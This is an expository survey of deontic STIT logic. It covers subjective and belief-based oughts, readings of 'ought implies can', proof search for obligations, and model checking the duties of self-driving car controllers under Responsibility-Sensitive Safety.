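4. ⊙ˢ[α cstit: A] → ◇[α knows: A]. Whatever α ought to do, she can do knowingly.
5. ⊙ˢ[α cstit: A] → [α knows: □⊙ˢ[α cstit: A]]. α knows what she subjectively ought to do, and knows it before she chooses.

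The fourth axiom is the principle that failed in puzzle 3. The objective ought satisfies neither it nor the fifth.

### What each approach costs

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen argue, among other objections to types, that Horty's condition on ignorance lets α know only what is settled. His ordinary knowledge operator therefore can't express that α knows which bet she is making, so he also needs the kstit operator. That operator assumes that agents always know which type of action they are performing, whereas the models without types can include an agent who doesn't.

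Another complaint is that the language cannot express as an axiom the requirement that indistinguishable moments offer the same types, because the requirement is about labels and the language has no terms for them. Adding a name for every type would, they argue, lead to infinitely many axioms. In 2023 Ramírez Abarca still listed it as an open question whether Horty's logic of epistemic oughts has an axiomatisation.

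He also points out that Horty's ordering of types ignores background states, so the farmer would no longer have a duty to sow the better seed. This is a small fault, since Horty could restore the background states.

In the other direction, Ramírez Abarca reports Horty and Pacuit's argument that a theory needs types to relate actions at different moments. He answers it with a theorem that extends work by Hein Duijf and colleagues on ability. The theorem applies to any of Horty's models with finitely many actions. A new model drops the action-type labels, and in it α can't tell two moment-history pairs apart exactly when, in the old model, she couldn't tell their moments apart and performs the same type of action on both. If the subjective ordering also ignores background states, α subjectively ought to see to A in the new model exactly where Horty's type-based ought held in the old one.

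So types aren't necessary in the logic. But the theorem also shows that a model without types still needs the information that was in the labels. Whoever builds the model has to decide that betting heads at m₁ looks to α like betting heads at m₂ and not like betting tails there. The obvious reason is that both are bets on heads, and so are of the same type. The main advantage of leaving types out is that the remaining logic has a short list of axioms.

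### Oughts based on belief

An agent who can't tell two moments apart may still think one much more likely. The subjective ought doesn't depend on how likely she thinks each moment is, so in puzzle 1 α has no obligation to bet heads even if she is almost certain that the coin is heads up. In 2021 Ramírez Abarca and Broersen added a doxastic (belief-based) ought, on which the optimal actions are those with the highest expected value by the agent's own probabilities.

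Their example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist must decide whether to give a patient an anaesthetic that is safe on an empty stomach and deadly after a meal. According to the chart, which is wrong, the patient hasn't eaten for hours. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies.

| | Patient has fasted | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |

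The patient has eaten, so the agent objectively ought to withhold the anaesthetic. Subjectively she has no obligation to give or withhold it, because giving it is better if the patient has fasted and worse if the patient has eaten. But she thinks it 90% likely that the patient has fasted. Giving the anaesthetic therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 for withholding it, so she doxastically ought to give it. Unlike the subjective ought, the doxastic ought can directly contradict the objective ought.

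To state the clause in general, let I(m/h) be the set of pairs that α can't tell apart from m/h, and let μ(X | Y) be the probability that she gives to X on the supposition that Y. The expected value of an action K at m is the sum, over every moment m′ that she can't tell apart from m and every history h′ in C(K, m′), of

μ(h′ | I(m′/h′)) × Value(h′).

⊙ᵇ[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if, for every action K with the highest expected value and every moment m′ that α can't tell apart from m, A is true on every history in C(K, m′).

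Probabilities determine which actions are optimal, but α has an obligation to bring about A only if the optimal actions guarantee A at every moment consistent with what she knows. If α is certain in puzzle 3 that the coin is heads up, she ought to bet heads. But she has no obligation to win, because she can be certain without knowing, and the coin may be tails up.

The set I(m′/h′) includes only pairs on which α performs the action in question, so her probability for each situation may change with the action she is considering. Oddly, what she doxastically ought to do can then conflict with what she subjectively ought to do. In a variation on the hospital case, if the patient has fasted, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. If the patient has eaten, both are worth 0. Giving it is never worse, so the anaesthetist subjectively ought to give it. But suppose her probability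 that the patient has fasted is 10% given that she gives the anaesthetic and 90% given that she withholds it. Giving it then has an expected value of 0.2 and withholding it 0.9, so she doxastically ought to withhold it.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a variation of this kind to show that the subjective ought doesn't imply the doxastic one. Their case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, though they don't discuss the resemblance. By this clause, someone who trusts the predictor ought to take only the closed box, while the objective and subjective oughts require taking both boxes. Anyone who prefers Horty's answer can require α to assign the same probabilities to the possible situations, including other agents' choices, whichever action she considers. The subjective and doxastic oughts then no longer conflict.

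### Axioms for belief, and what the proofs cover

In the 2021 logic, α believes A if she gives it probability 1. She believes A given B if she gives A probability 1 on the supposition that B, together with what she knows. Usually one defines such conditional probabilities by dividing by the probability of B, which is impossible if that probability is 0. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen treat conditional probability as basic instead, so that an agent can revise her beliefs after learning something she had thought certainly false. Their axioms for belief include these:

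- If α knows A, she believes A given any B.
- If α believes A given B, she knows that she does, and if she doesn't, she knows that too.
- α believes B given B.
- If α already believes A given B, then learning A as well as B changes none of her beliefs.

The doxastic ought satisfies the same five axioms as the subjective one, with ⊙ᵇ in place of ⊙ˢ. So α always knows what she doxastically ought to do, and can do it knowingly. By a further axiom, if she has no such obligation, she knows it is settled that she has none.

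The whole system is complete and decidable, but for a wider class of models than the examples use. These models consist of possible worlds instead of a tree, and have a separate scale of value for each of the three oughts. The 2019 system needed two scales, one for the objective ought and one for the subjective. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen admitted that using two scales was "not grounded philosophically", since the two oughts are supposed to differ in what the agent knows, not in what is good. A logic that contains only the subjective ought needs just one scale.

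The extra scales change the logic because they allow α to have an objective obligation to see to A and a subjective obligation to see to ¬A, for instance if one scale ranks gambling highest and the other ranks refraining highest. This conflict is impossible with a single scale. But the 2019 axioms hold in both kinds of model, so they can't be used to prove that it is impossible. They are therefore incomplete for the single-scale models that motivated them. Ramírez Abarca's thesis lists completeness for a system with both oughts and a single scale as an open problem.

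### Blame and excuse

This work on knowledge is also meant to determine when an agent is to blame. Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan had earlier studied how knowledge creates duties. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient is bleeding ought to stop the bleeding. Ramírez Abarca is more interested in how ignorance excuses. If the doctor doesn't know how to stop the bleeding, we should excuse the failure, even though the doctor ought to stop it. He starts from the common view that an agent is to blame only if it has failed to meet an obligation. When there are several oughts, blame therefore depends on which one the agent failed to meet.

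The objective ought is a poor guide to blame. In puzzle 1, someone who bets tails when the coin is heads up violates an objective obligation but no subjective one, and it would be harsh to blame her for bad luck. In puzzle 2, someone who gambles and wins violates no objective obligation. She does violate a subjective one, which is the right result because she took a pointless risk. A friend who could see the coin should still use the objective ought to advise her, and it also explains what she might later regret.

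The anaesthetist's case supports the same division. Ramírez Abarca follows Broersen in distinguishing three kinds of responsibility. An agent is causally responsible for a result if it brings the result about, informationally responsible if it does so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it also does so intentionally. The anaesthetist is causally responsible for the death but didn't knowingly cause it. She did nothing wrong by the subjective ought, which permits either choice. The doxastic ought also explains why giving the anaesthetic was the right decision, given what she believed.

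But the doxastic ought makes it too easy to excuse an agent. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe her belief as false but justified, and the justification is surely part of why we excuse her. Their models contain her probabilities but not her reasons for them. A colleague who never read the chart and just assumed that the patient had fasted could assign the same probabilities, and would then have the same doxastic obligation to give the anaesthetic.

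Deliberate ignorance is also a problem for the subjective ought. Suppose α could look at the coin in puzzle 1 before betting. If she looks, she subjectively ought to bet on the side she sees. If she doesn't, she has no obligation to bet, so she can escape an obligation by refusing to find out. Any blame for not looking has to come from the earlier moment, when she could have looked, but these logics evaluate one choice at a time and don't connect the two moments.

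The same questions arise for machines, which partly motivate the project. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hope that logics of this kind will help people test the ethical behaviour of AI systems by theorem proving and model checking. Suppose a machine had read the faulty chart and given the anaesthetic. It would fail a test against the objective ought but pass one against the doxastic ought. Testers who ran only the doxastic test would miss a machine that ignored charts altogether but ended up with the same probabilities.

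## 2019 to 2026: the optimal set without utilities

To test a machine by theorem proving, one needs an "ought" that a program can reason with. Horty's definition is awkward for this because it compares the values of histories within every background state. But with finitely many actions, an agent's obligations depend only on which histories are optimal. The models in Van Berkel and Lyon's *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) therefore contain no values and directly mark which histories are optimal for each agent.

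### Marking the optimal worlds

Lyon and van Berkel later put the idea in its simplest form. To Murakami's single-moment models, without their values, they add a set of optimal worlds for each agent α. This set, I_α, must meet three conditions:

1. I_α contains only worlds that are possible at this moment.
2. I_α is not empty.
3. If I_α contains a world, it contains every other world in the same action of α.

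So I_α consists of one or more complete actions. The clause for "ought" is then very short:

⊙[α cstit: A] is true at w if and only if A is true at every world in I_α.

Van Berkel and Lyon prove that this change does not affect which formulas are valid. One half of the proof turns a marked model into one with values. The easiest way is to use only the values 0 and 1, as in the reduction of Murakami's models, and to give 1 to the worlds that are optimal for all the agents. The marked actions are then exactly the optimal ones by Horty's definition.

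Some individual models have no marked counterpart. For example, when α can name any sum for the hospital, no world satisfies all her obligations, so I_α would have to be empty.

### What the marks gain and lose

Van Berkel and Lyon dropped utilities because moral problems are often hard to quantify and because each way of assigning utilities leads to its own puzzles. With marks, the optimal set can come from a statute, a promise or a religious rule as easily as from a sum of welfare. This answers the charge of utilitarian bias more directly than giving each agent a separate scale does.

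Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the advantage with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who are riding towards each other on a two-lane road in Britain. Each can keep left or right.

| | Kai keeps left | Kai keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Jade keeps left | they pass safely | they collide |
| Jade keeps right | they collide | they pass safely |

The law requires cyclists to keep left, so I_Jade contains the two worlds in the top row and I_Kai contains the two in the left-hand column. Jade and Kai each ought to keep left, and if both do, they pass safely.

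This result is hard to get from dominance. Jade has only two actions, so she ought to keep left only if keeping left dominates keeping right. Keeping left would then have to be at least as good even when Kai keeps right, so a collision would have to rank at least as high as passing safely. The conversion above guarantees that some assignment of numbers ranks them this way, but nobody would accept those numbers as a measure of how good the outcomes are.

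The drawback is that the model no longer shows why an action is optimal. It represents neither the statute nor its purpose of preventing collisions. If Britain switched to driving on the right, somebody would have to change which actions are marked as optimal. In the farmer's case, by contrast, new harvest figures would change her obligations without any further decision about what she ought to do. If somebody marks the wrong actions, nobody can detect the mistake from the rest of the model.

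### Readings of "ought implies can"

The marks make it easy to drop one condition at a time and see which principles fail. "Ought implies can" is a good test, because philosophers disagree about what "can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* formalises ten readings. The paper is from the 2020 DEON conference on deontic logic, whose proceedings came out in 2021, though a copy appeared online in April 2026.

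To allow for the weaker readings, the paper starts with a weaker operator than Horty's. O_αA means "it ought to be, for α, that A", and is true if A holds at every world that is ideal for α. These worlds may be out of everyone's reach. Eight of the readings say what must hold if O_αA does:

| Meaning of "can" | What O_αA implies | Valid for Horty's ought? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬O_α¬A | yes |
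| Actual possibility | ◇A | yes |
| Ability | ◇[α cstit: A] | yes |
| Violability | ◇¬A | no |
| Refrainability | ◇[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] | no |
| Opportunity | ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | no |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇¬A | no |
| Control | ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[α cstit: ¬A] | no |

It is logically possible for someone tied to a chair to open the window, but not actually possible. An eclipse of the moon may be actually possible, but nobody is able to bring one about. E. J. Lemmon denied that obligation requires even logical possibility, because he thought that people in moral dilemmas have contradictory obligations. Michael Stocker arguably held a much stronger requirement, that obligation requires control.

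The two remaining readings, which the paper connects with Jaakko Hintikka, are weaker in a different way, because one requires only that A *ought* to be possible for α and the other only that she *ought* to be able to see to it. Horty's ought satisfies both readings.

Horty's definition therefore validates the ability reading but none of the five readings below it in the table. Those five fail because Horty's ought also covers whatever is settled, such as last year's poor harvest, and nobody can violate such an obligation.

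Each of these readings implies the next: control, ability together with opportunity, ability, actual possibility, and logical possibility. Anyone who accepts one must therefore accept the weaker ones too. The paper introduces refrainability as a stronger requirement than violability, but the two are equivalent in this logic. If A is false at some world, α does not see to A there, and in the Chellas sense, not seeing to A counts as refraining from it.

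Each of the first three readings corresponds to a condition on the ideal worlds. Logical possibility requires that there be at least one ideal world. Actual possibility follows if the ideal worlds also lie within the present moment, and ability follows if they also include every world in at least one action. If every world in the same action as an ideal world is also ideal, O_αA is equivalent to ⊙[α cstit: A], which is Horty's ought.

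The example of Albert and his medal shows the difference between actual possibility and ability. Suppose the only ideal world is the one where he wins. Then it ought to be, for Albert, that he wins. Winning is possible, but even his best effort does not guarantee it. The ability reading rules out such an obligation. Horty's ought also rules it out, because it counts every world that Albert's best effort leaves open as optimal, including the one where he tries his hardest and loses.

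The control reading looks too strong. Suppose α ought to shut the front door on a night when a storm may blow it shut anyway. She cannot guarantee that it stays open, so on the control reading she has no obligation to shut it.

The paper makes the last five readings hold by restricting them to obligations that can be violated, much as the deliberative ought does. The violability principle then holds trivially, since its conclusion is part of its premise. The paper concedes that this may seem ad hoc. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, returned to the ten readings using non-normal modal logics, which drop some of SDL's principles.

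### Searching for a proof or a countermodel

The paper uses a labelled sequent calculus, a variant of the sequent calculi Gerhard Gentzen invented in the 1930s, to find out which readings imply which. A sequent has a list of assumptions on the left and a list of claims on the right, and it is valid if at least one claim is true whenever all the assumptions are. In the labelled version, assumptions such as "u is optimal for α" describe worlds, and each claim is labelled with the name of the world it is about.

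The search starts with the formula to be proved and works backwards. Each rule copies a truth condition or one of the conditions on models. Every claim in the search is part of the original formula, so a program does not have to guess intermediate results.

Lyon and van Berkel give a short derivation of the ability reading for Horty's ought:

⊙[α cstit: p] → ◇[α cstit: p].

A conditional is true if its first part is false or its second part is true. So the search starts with no facts and two claims about a world x, ¬⊙[α cstit: p] and ◇[α cstit: p], which stay on the right throughout.

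| Step | New fact | New claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z is optimal for α | | I_α is not empty |
| 2 | | [α cstit: p] at z | If this is true, so is ◇[α cstit: p] |
| 3 | u is in the same action as z | p at u | If p holds at any such u, the claim in step 2 is true |
| 4 | u is optimal for α | | I_α contains complete actions |
| 5 | | ¬p at u | If this is true, so is ¬⊙[α cstit: p], because u is optimal |

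The right-hand side now contains both p and ¬p at u. One of them must be true, which completes the proof.

Without the condition that I_α contains complete actions, step 4 is impossible and the search fails. Making every remaining claim false then turns the failed search into a countermodel, in which p is true at z, which is optimal, and false at u, which is not optimal but belongs to the same action. This is Albert's case, where p is "Albert wins".

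*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can* uses the same method to show that logical possibility does not imply that α ought to be able to fulfil her obligation. In that case the search would go on forever, and a person has to see by inspection that it will never succeed, so a program needs a rule for when to stop. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) had already given such a rule for single-agent stit logics without "ought". *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (Lyon 2021) then extended proof search to deontic stit logics.

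With several agents, the rule for their independence can keep a search going indefinitely. For any worlds x and y, the search must add a world that lies in both α's action at x and β's action at y. It can then combine the new world with others to add still more. Lyon and van Berkel prevent this by never applying the rule to worlds that it introduced. Each of these worlds shares its actions with older worlds, so combinations of the older worlds already cover it. The procedure also stops developing a world if an earlier world on the same branch has the same formulas. Lyon and van Berkel argue that a 2020 procedure by Negri and Pavlović, for stit without an "ought", may fail to stop because it lacks this check.

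Lyon and van Berkel propose three uses for the procedure. Given a list of facts and obligations, it can check whether an agent has some further obligation, whether an action she is considering complies with the list, and whether she can still fulfil all her obligations together. In the first case, the proof shows which items on the list the obligation follows from. If the law requires Jade to keep left and she cannot keep left and right at once, a proof shows that she ought not to keep right. But it does not explain why she ought to keep left. They also concede that such methods may be too slow for decisions in real time.

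### Obligations over time

Van Berkel and Lyon extended Murakami's single-moment language with operators for "it will always be the case that" and "it has always been the case that", and proved their axioms complete. They also found that Murakami's reduction of all values to 0 and 1, which is harmless at a single moment, causes problems across multiple moments.

An extended version of Anne's story shows the problem. Besides her duty to fly to her aunt or, failing that, to phone, suppose that if she flies, she ought to give her aunt a present when she arrives. Each history keeps its value over time, as in Horty's models, but the only values are 0 and 1:

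1. Once Anne has flown, she ought to give the present only if doing so is better than not doing so. So flying and giving it is worth 1, and flying without giving it is worth 0.
2. Flying dominates staying at home only if every history on which she stays is at most as good as every history on which she flies. So all the histories on which she stays are worth 0.
3. Phoning is then no better than not phoning, so if she stays at home, she has no obligation to phone.

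The values 3, 2, 1 and 0, or separate marks for each moment, would give her all three obligations. Van Berkel and Lyon show that the problem is general when there are only two values. If each agent has an obligation it can violate, then either all histories on which everyone complies are worth 1, or all histories on which everyone violates their obligation are worth 0. In the first case, nobody can have an obligation they could violate after everyone has complied. In the second, nobody can have one after everyone has violated theirs, which is when an obligation to make amends would matter most.

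They left open whether their temporal logic is decidable. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* proves decidability for a related logic, with operators for "at the next moment" and "until". Interpreted systems are models from computer science in which each history is a sequence of numbered stages. Two histories belong to the same moment at a given stage if they were in the same states at all earlier stages. At each moment, the model labels at least one of each agent's actions as allowed, and the agent ought to see to whatever every one of its allowed actions guarantees. The allowed actions are the marked set again, called "allowed" instead of "optimal".

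For a single moment, this logic has the same principles of obligation as Murakami's, but organises them differently. Murakami took "ought implies can" as an axiom, and the ban on conflicting obligations followed from it. Here the ban is an axiom and "ought implies can" follows:

1. Suppose α ought to see to it that A, but none of her actions guarantees A. Then it is settled that she does not see to it that A.
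2. She ought to see to whatever is settled, so she ought to see to it that she does not see to A.
3. By another axiom, if she ought to see to A, she ought to see to it that she does so herself.
4. The obligations in steps 2 and 3 conflict, which the ban excludes.

The new operators can express duties such as a borrower's duty to pay interest until she repays the loan. They can also express what the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a power, the ability to change people's legal relations. Suppose β offers to sell α a phone. Let P be "α pays" and D "β hands over the phone". By accepting, α can bring it about that both of them have new obligations:

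◇[α cstit: X(⊙[α cstit: P] ∧ ⊙[β cstit: D])],

where X means "at the next moment". The X is necessary because what anyone ought to do now is already settled, so nobody can create or cancel a present obligation. The formula is only an approximation, because ◇ expresses what α can physically do, and Hohfeld distinguished legal power from physical power.

The completeness proof merges worlds that agree on all the formulas relevant to the one being tested. This leaves a finite model, so a program can decide any formula by checking all the models up to a size limit. This limit may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the paper describes it as a very rough upper bound and a faster method as likely to exist.

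Unlike Murakami's models, these do not explain why an action is allowed, and they do not connect an agent's obligations at different times. If the borrower ought to pay interest this year and fails to, it does not follow that she ought to pay it next year. Whoever builds a model with labels has to add that obligation separately, whereas in a model that gives each history a fixed value, it could follow from ranking late payment above no payment.

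## 2020 to 2021: checking the obligations of self-driving cars

Van Berkel and Lyon dropped Horty's values partly because moral problems are hard to quantify. Self-driving cars are easier to quantify, since engineers often build controllers that choose manoeuvres by maximising a score. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore kept Horty's values and used them to work out what a controller ought to do. They first presented the method in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* and revised it in 2021.

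The method checks whether a controller has an obligation, not whether it meets it. A controller has an obligation to yield if all its optimal actions guarantee that it yields, and it meets the obligation if it does yield. A controller could have the obligation and break it, or could happen to yield every time although its values don't favour yielding.

Engineers more often verify how a system behaves than what it ought to do. For instance, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following certain rules never run into the car ahead. The proof does not establish which duties the cars have, but behaviour and duties are connected, because a controller that always performs an optimal action meets all its duties.

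### Do not hit anyone from behind

The rules in both cases are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by others on a highway can do nothing to stop them from driving into it. They therefore require only that a car never cause an accident, and they build their model on five rules:

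1. Never run into the back of another car.
2. Don't move into another lane recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and don't just take it.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless this would cause a different one.

Behind the first rule is a formula for a safe distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as c, while the car behind accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at b. If their speeds are v₁ in front and v₂ behind, the car behind needs a gap of at least

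v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/2b − v₁²/2c,

or zero if this is negative. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of one second, and a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. When the gap becomes too small, the car behind must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than c.

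Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out such calculations, because they are interested in the part of the controller that decides what to do, not in the part that steers and brakes. Let H be "α hits the car in front". They offer two versions of the rule:

- ⊙[α cstit: ¬H]. α ought to see to it that it does not hit the car in front.
- ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: H]]. α ought to see to it that it does not deliberately guarantee a crash.

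| Situation | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action guarantees that there is no crash | true | true |
| Some optimal action leaves a crash open, but none guarantees one | false | true |
| A crash is avoidable, but some optimal action guarantees one | false | false |
| A crash is unavoidable | false | true |

The 2020 paper argues for the second version, saying that the first is impossible to meet once a crash is unavoidable. But ought implies can in Horty's logic, so α no longer has the first duty at that point. The 2021 paper notes this and describes it as an advantage, because the controller's objectives then update automatically.

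Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, is less satisfied with the same feature. People can reason about norms that nobody can still meet, but this logic cannot express them. Under this logic, if α has driven so fast that it can no longer stop, it now has no duty to avoid the crash, and any fault must lie in its earlier choices.

The second row of the table matters more, because it describes ordinary traffic. Over any long stretch of road, no single action guarantees no crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that a car would then keep violating the first version, but by Horty's definition it wouldn't have that duty. It would still have the second duty, which is easy to meet. Even a car that tailgates at high speed complies, because it doesn't guarantee a crash.

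Neither version captures what RSS requires, which is safety on the assumption that other drivers behave reasonably. The assumption could go into the duty itself. Let R be "the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than c", and let H cover only the time until α's next decision. The duty is then

⊙[α cstit: R → ¬H].

A car at a safe distance can guarantee R → ¬H whatever the car in front does. A tailgating car doesn't guarantee it, so tailgating would violate this duty.

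### Right of way is given, not taken

Let P be "α drives through the junction" and G "every other car gives way to α". α takes the right of way if P is true and G is false, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first write the rule as

⊙[α cstit: ¬(P ∧ ¬G)].

In other words, α ought to see to it that either it stays out of the junction or everybody else gives way. They reject this version because of what it implies for a car that skids on a wet road:

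1. On every optimal history, α stays out or the others give way.
2. α is skidding and cannot stay out, so P is settled.
3. So the others give way on every optimal history, and α ought to see to it that they do.

They call this unreasonable because α doesn't control the other cars. But if the others can refuse to give way at that moment, the independence of agents implies that α cannot guarantee G. The duty in step 1 then no longer holds, so step 3 doesn't follow. α acquires the strange duty only if it can make the others yield, perhaps by sliding across the whole junction and forcing them to stop. A designer who insists that the rule hold in every state still has a problem, because no choice of values could make it hold for a skidding car that cannot force the others to stop.

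Their replacement says that α ought to see to it that, at all times, it stays out if it has not been granted the right of way. With g for "α has been granted the right of way", this is

⊙[α cstit: always (¬g → ¬P)].

They describe this as a more passive attitude, but "if not g, then not P" is equivalent to "not P, or g". The new rule therefore has the same form as the old one, and the same three steps lead to the conclusion that a skidding car ought to see to it that it has been granted the right of way. A conditional ought would work better, with α obliged to stay out given that nobody has let it through. When α can't stay out, this duty lapses and implies nothing about what the others should do.

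The prohibition is also not enough by itself, because the cars could all comply by waiting forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a group ought, under which the cars together ought to see to it that one of them gets the right of way.

### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also argue that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others. Suppose α keeps braking for no good reason. The car behind has to brake each time, and eventually a third car runs into it. Let C be "two other cars collide", and read [α dstit: C] as "α facilitates the collision". The argument is:

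1. RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents that it might be in itself. So α may refrain from refraining from facilitating C.
2. To refrain from refraining from something is to do it.
3. So α may facilitate C.

The second step is sound, though it resembles a play on words. Belnap's *Before refraining* discusses it as a conjecture about his earlier stit operator. *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) concerns the same theory, in which the conjecture holds if no agent makes infinitely many choices in a finite time.

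The deliberative operator needs no such condition. An agent refrains from A if it does not see to A but could have. So it refrains from refraining if it is not refraining but could have been. Such an agent either sees to A or could never have seen to A. The second case is impossible, because an agent that could never have seen to A could not have refrained from it either. So the agent sees to A. Conversely, an agent that deliberatively sees to A is not refraining, but could have refrained by choosing another action that left A open.

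The first step is much weaker. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite two remarks by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but these are about computation. A car works out how hard it must brake with respect to each neighbour separately, then obeys the strictest limit. This doesn't permit it to cause trouble between its neighbours. RSS also limits how hard a car may brake when another is too close behind. According to Mobileye's web page about the rules, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car is required to swerve around a sudden obstacle only if this would not cause a different collision.

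Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every car complies, no collisions occur on a road where all lanes share the same geometry. So the third car in the example must have broken a rule. α's repeated braking is pointless and dangerous, but RSS permits it as long as α stays within the limits. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas are therefore right that there is a gap, but it follows directly from what the rules leave out, without any reasoning about refraining.

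Their formula also fails to describe the example. [α dstit: C] requires α's braking to guarantee the collision, but the collision depends on how two other drivers react. Forbidding α to see to C would therefore not forbid the braking. The braking is wrong because it makes an accident more likely, which Horty's logic cannot express because it has no probabilities.

### From an automaton to its duties

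Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, which is a set of states with transitions between them, rather than as a tree of moments. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define a *stit automaton*, in which each transition has an action and a numerical weight. The same action may lead from one state to several others, because the controller doesn't decide everything that happens. Following the transitions from a given state produces a tree, in which each infinite run of the automaton is a history.

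A further function combines the weights w₀, w₁, w₂, ... along a run into the value of that history. It could be the lowest weight, the long-run average, or a discounted sum,

w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + ..., with γ between 0 and 1,

which gives less importance to later weights. If each weight is the time left before a collision at the current speeds, taking the lowest weight means judging a history by its narrowest escape.

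To check whether the controller ought to see to it that A in a given state, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each action available in that state, build a version of the automaton whose runs all begin with that action.
2. Find the best value u and the worst value ℓ of any run of this version.
3. Discard the action if some other action's worst value is higher than u.
4. For each remaining action, check whether every run that begins with it satisfies A. If the answer is always yes, the controller has the obligation.

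Suppose a car can stay behind a slow lorry, with values from 6 to 8, or overtake it, with values from 0 to 5. The algorithm discards overtaking because its highest value, 5, is below the lowest value of staying behind, 6. Every run that begins with staying behind keeps the car in its lane for now, so the car ought to see to it that it stays in its lane.

The last step uses CTL*, a standard logic for statements about what happens on some or all runs of a system. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program passes this step to nuXmv, an existing tool for checking such statements. The running time grows linearly with the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula.

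The algorithm treats the state it checks as the start of the tree and ignores how the car got there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that this makes no difference for discounted sums and long-run averages. They don't prove it for the lowest weight, and it can be false in that case. Suppose the car has already come within one second of a collision. No history that includes this near miss can be worth more than 1, so all the histories that stay safer afterwards are tied. If the tree includes the near miss, the car may lose its duty to choose the safest of them.

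### Ties and background states

Ties also cause a problem for the third step. Suppose action K always leads to a value of 5, while action K′ leads to values ranging from 5 to 10.

| | Worst value | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 5 |
| K′ | 5 | 10 |

Under Horty's ordering, K′ is at least as good as K because every value in K′ is at least 5. K isn't at least as good as K′, because 5 is less than 10. So K′ dominates K and is the only optimal action. But the algorithm discards K only if the worst value of K′ is *higher* than 5. It isn't, so both actions remain, and the controller appears to have no duty to choose K′.

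These are the values in Bartha's example of a child who can keep 5 dollars or bet them without risk of loss. The child ought to bet under Horty's definition but has no obligation to bet under the algorithm.

The mistake is easy to correct. The algorithm should discard K if K's best value is no higher than the worst value of K′, unless the best and worst values of K and K′ are all equal. The proof of correctness in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* begins with the correct comparison but doesn't account for the stricter one that the algorithm uses.

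More seriously, the algorithm ignores background states. The farmer's old seed yields between 1 and 4 tonnes and the new seed between 2 and 5. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps both seeds, although the new one is better whatever her neighbour does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas include background states when they state Horty's definition, but comparing ranges matches that definition, apart from ties, only when there is a single background state. For a car, the algorithm treats other drivers' actions as uncertainty about the outcome of the car's own action.

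Both differences mean that the algorithm may keep actions that Horty's definition excludes, but it never discards an optimal one. Every obligation it reports therefore holds on Horty's definition, though it may miss some. A permission is the absence of an obligation to do otherwise, so the algorithm may also report that a car is permitted to do something that, on Horty's definition, it ought not to do.

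### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their program on a controller that Alain Girault designed in 2004 for joining and leaving a highway. Girault had shown that if every car uses the controller, no cars collide and each one either completes its manoeuvre or safely abandons it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's automaton allows for other cars that don't use the controller, so a collision is possible from every state except the one in which α has decided not to enter the highway.

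The program first confirmed that α can get onto the highway, that it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and that some run never includes a collision. It then tested for a duty to avoid collisions:

⊙[α cstit: always ¬collision].

The automaton does not have this duty in any state from which a collision is possible. It doesn't even have the weaker duty to avoid a collision at the next step. Another driver may crash into α whatever it does, so none of its actions guarantees safety. Since ought implies can, α has neither duty, and changing the weights would not help. McNamara's driver likewise had no duty to arrive, because somebody might hit her on the way.

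Making the duty conditional doesn't make it hold either. According to the program, it is false that α ought to see to it that no collision ever happens, even given that none does. The condition removes histories with collisions only when the algorithm compares the actions. The best action must still guarantee safety on all its histories, including the removed ones.

The test for permission is too easy to pass for the same reason. Suppose α is an ambulance that may need to leave the highway early. The program reported that α is permitted to see to it that it reaches the exit within four steps. This means only that α reaches the exit in time in some optimal history. By the same test, α is permitted to see to it that it collides at the next step, since it has no duty to avoid doing so. The ambulance would not have the stronger permission, which requires an optimal action that guarantees an early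 exit, because any action may end in a collision first.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the automaton so that α can yield or refuse to yield when it passes the entry, where another car β may want to join. They also removed most of the transitions to a collision, so that a collision can happen only if α refuses to yield and β drives aggressively. They gave yielding a high weight, which made it the only optimal action at the entry. With these changes, α ought to see to it that there is no collision at the next step.

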